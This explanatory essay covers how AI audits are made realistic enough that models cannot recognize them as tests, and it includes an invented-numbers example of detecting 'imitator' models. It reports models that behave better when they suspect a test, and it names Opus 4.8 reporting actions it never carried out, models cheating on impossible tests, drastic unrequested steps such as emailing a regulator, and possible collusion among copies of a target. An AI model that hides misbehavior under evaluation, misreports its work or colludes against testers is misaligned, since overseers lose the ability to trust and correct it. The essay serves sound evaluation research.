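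Data about real users offer a more direct standard of plausibility. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and scored dozens of models on 14 behaviors. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce also trains agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behavior. It uses them, according to its description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, to establish a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows the behavior.

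An example with invented numbers shows how restricting the search to plausible inputs could help. Suppose an unrestricted search makes 90% of imitators and 80% of aligned models fail, while a restricted search makes 30% of imitators and 1% of aligned models fail. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is an imitator by the imitators' failure rate divided by the aligned models' failure rate. The last two columns assume even odds before the test.

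| Search (invented numbers) | Imitators that fail | Aligned models that fail | Effect of a failure on the odds | Chance of an imitator after a failure | Chance of an imitator after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any input | 90% | 80% | × 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Plausible inputs only | 30% | 1% | × 30 | 97% | 41% |

The restricted search catches only a third as many imitators, but each failure it finds is much stronger evidence that the model is an imitator. The tester's distinguishing advantage rises from 0.10 to 0.29. Even so, if only one model in a hundred is an imitator, a failure on a plausible input raises the probability that the model is an imitator from 1% to 23%, so most such failures come from aligned models.

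A pass on the restricted search is weak evidence, because 70% of the imitators also pass. A pass on the unrestricted search would be more reassuring, but only one in five aligned models would pass.

Repeating the restricted search helps if each search is an independent chance for the model to fail. If imitators fail each search 30% of the time and aligned models 1% of the time, passing ten searches lowers the estimated probability that a model is an imitator from 50% to 3%. But perhaps the same 30% of imitators fail every time, and the rest always pass because they recognize the test. If aligned models are just as consistent, the first pass lowers the estimate to 41%, and further searches don't change it.

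### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. An imitator with this ability can answer as π0 would in tests and behave differently in deployment. Testers can then expose it only with inputs it mistakes for deployment, because on any other input it hides the difference, however large.

Models now often say in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Kirk and colleagues in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits. In the Bloom benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues saw recurring suspicion in four of the 16 models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude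 Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.

Real requests seem to arouse much less suspicion. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of harmful conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs. The models voiced suspicion about 1% of the time. The audits behind the 17% to 21% figures involved different models and much longer conversations, so this is not a controlled comparison.

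A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so Kissane and colleagues use a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model sees an audit transcript next to a real one and has to pick the real one. The win rate is how often it wrongly picks the audit, which would be 50% if the two kinds were indistinguishable. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had each target judge audits of itself, the win rates were 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. These models can thus usually tell an adaptive auditor's conversations from real ones when they see the two side by side. A model in the middle of a conversation has no second transcript to compare it with, so Ahlqvist and colleagues regard this measure as closer to an upper bound on awareness, and voiced suspicion as a lower bound.

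The measure has two flaws. Judges favor whichever transcript comes second: an audit's win rate changes with its position by 30 to 43 percentage points when Sonnet 4.5 is the judge, and by 7 to 9 points when Opus 4.5 is. Judges also tend to mistake real situations for tests when they are harmful or strange. When Kissane and colleagues paired real conversations with each other, Sonnet 4.5 judged the harmful ones least realistic. An imitator that made the same mistake would also behave well in some real conversations, often those where misbehavior would matter most.

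Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 150 of Bloom's tests of whether Sonnet 4.5 favors itself, the model did so less in conversations where it showed high evaluation awareness, and removing conversations that looked suspicious or unrealistic slightly raised the failure rate. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 report that reducing evaluation awareness increases misaligned behavior.

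### Making tests harder to recognize

Some clues that a scenario is a test come from a careless simulation, such as a file that contradicts an earlier one or a user who behaves implausibly. Others come from the task itself. A model that receives unusual authority and a secret memo about its own shutdown has reason to suspect a test even if every file looks realistic. Auditors can remove the first kind of clue, but removing the second may also remove the temptation they wanted to study.

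For the second version of Petri, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if it seems unrealistic. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand, for example by adding concrete names and places and making opportunities for misbehavior less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the new instructions alone by 21.7%.

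The rate of misaligned behavior stayed about the same for most targets, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some models didn't notice the opportunities because they came later and amid more routine material. A target can therefore pass a realistic test because it never reached the decision that the tester cared about.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code in five scenarios where the target has to make a program pass an impossible test and is told not to change the test. In 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target, Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often than before. They caution that some models might change their behavior only when they are more than 99% sure which situation they are in. A test that lowers such a model's suspicion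 from near certainty to 70% would have a better win rate without revealing anything new.

The same materials left the win rate near zero in a scenario where the target learns that someone is about to shut it down and can prevent it. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%, probably because the situation itself looks like a test.

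Ahlqvist and colleagues use the target itself to improve the audit. Before each message from the auditor, their method, called critique refinement, works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message.
2. A copy of the target criticizes each draft and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft, and a copy of the target picks the more realistic of the two versions. Each draft goes through two rounds of this.
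4. The four results compete in pairs, with a copy of the target again choosing, and the winner goes to the actual target.

On 149 seed instructions, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 10% to 26%, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14% to 23%, Opus 4.8's from 2% to 7%, and GPT-5.5's from 1% to 6%. One drawback is that the audits drifted from their original purpose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for following the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and fell less for the other targets. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the specific purpose of the audit only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. The win rate still improved in audits that stayed on topic.

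A second technique, DISH, runs the target inside the software that customers use, such as the coding agent Claude Code, while the auditor still supplies the user's messages and the tool results. For coding tasks, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other targets were not statistically significant. DISH did not reduce voiced suspicion, but adding critique refinement to it did. For Opus 4.7, the average suspicion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 with DISH alone to 0.01 with both.

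These simulations are unconvincing even when the task is ordinary. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first messages from 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique on its own reached a win rate of 20%.

### Searching harder or searching realistically

Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared critique refinement with a longer search that used a similar amount of compute. They allowed the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it roll back the conversation, which typically produced five to nine branches per audit. From each audit, they picked the branch with the most concerning behavior. These branches were more concerning than the audits with critique refinement, but far less realistic. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 also voiced more suspicion in them than in ordinary audits.

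Picking the most realistic branch instead did not solve the problem. For Sonnet 4.6, this method's win rate was 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seed instructions. This is the most direct evidence so far that searching harder makes a test easier to recognize. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary audits, and a long simulation is more likely to contain something that reveals it is a test.

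Ahlqvist and colleagues prefer the longer search for finding as much misbehavior as possible in current models, which they think rarely adjust their behavior to tests. For a suspected imitator, they prefer realism. If a tester reports the worst branch of a long search, an honest but imperfect model could look worse than an imitator that noticed the search and behaved well.

More realistic audits found different misbehavior, and the change was not in the same direction for every model. The auditor's requests became less blatant and built up more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, even after identifying the problem in its own reasoning. In long tasks, Opus 4.8 reported actions that it had not carried out. GPT-5.5's behavior became less concerning, because much of its earlier misbehavior had been drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that the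 realistic scenarios no longer provoked. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a finding by Lindner and colleagues that more realism and less prodding reduced sabotage by Gemini agents to nearly zero. Unrealistic tests can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is.

Critique refinement also depends on honest help from the system under test. If the target is an imitator, its copies could recommend changes that secretly signal that the conversation is a test, or choose versions that contain such a signal. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it. They expect testers could detect such collusion in current and near-future models. Another model could act as the critic, though it might miss clues that only the target would notice.

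Testers can avoid much of the simulation by starting from records of real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In deployment simulation, OpenAI takes the openings of real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. Evaluation awareness then stays close to its level in ordinary traffic. But the tester can't choose the inputs, so a replay will probably miss a rare trigger, as would any test on a fixed distribution. LURE replays a record of an agent's real work and adds a test request at the end. The tester can choose this request freely, but it is the part most likely to give the test away.
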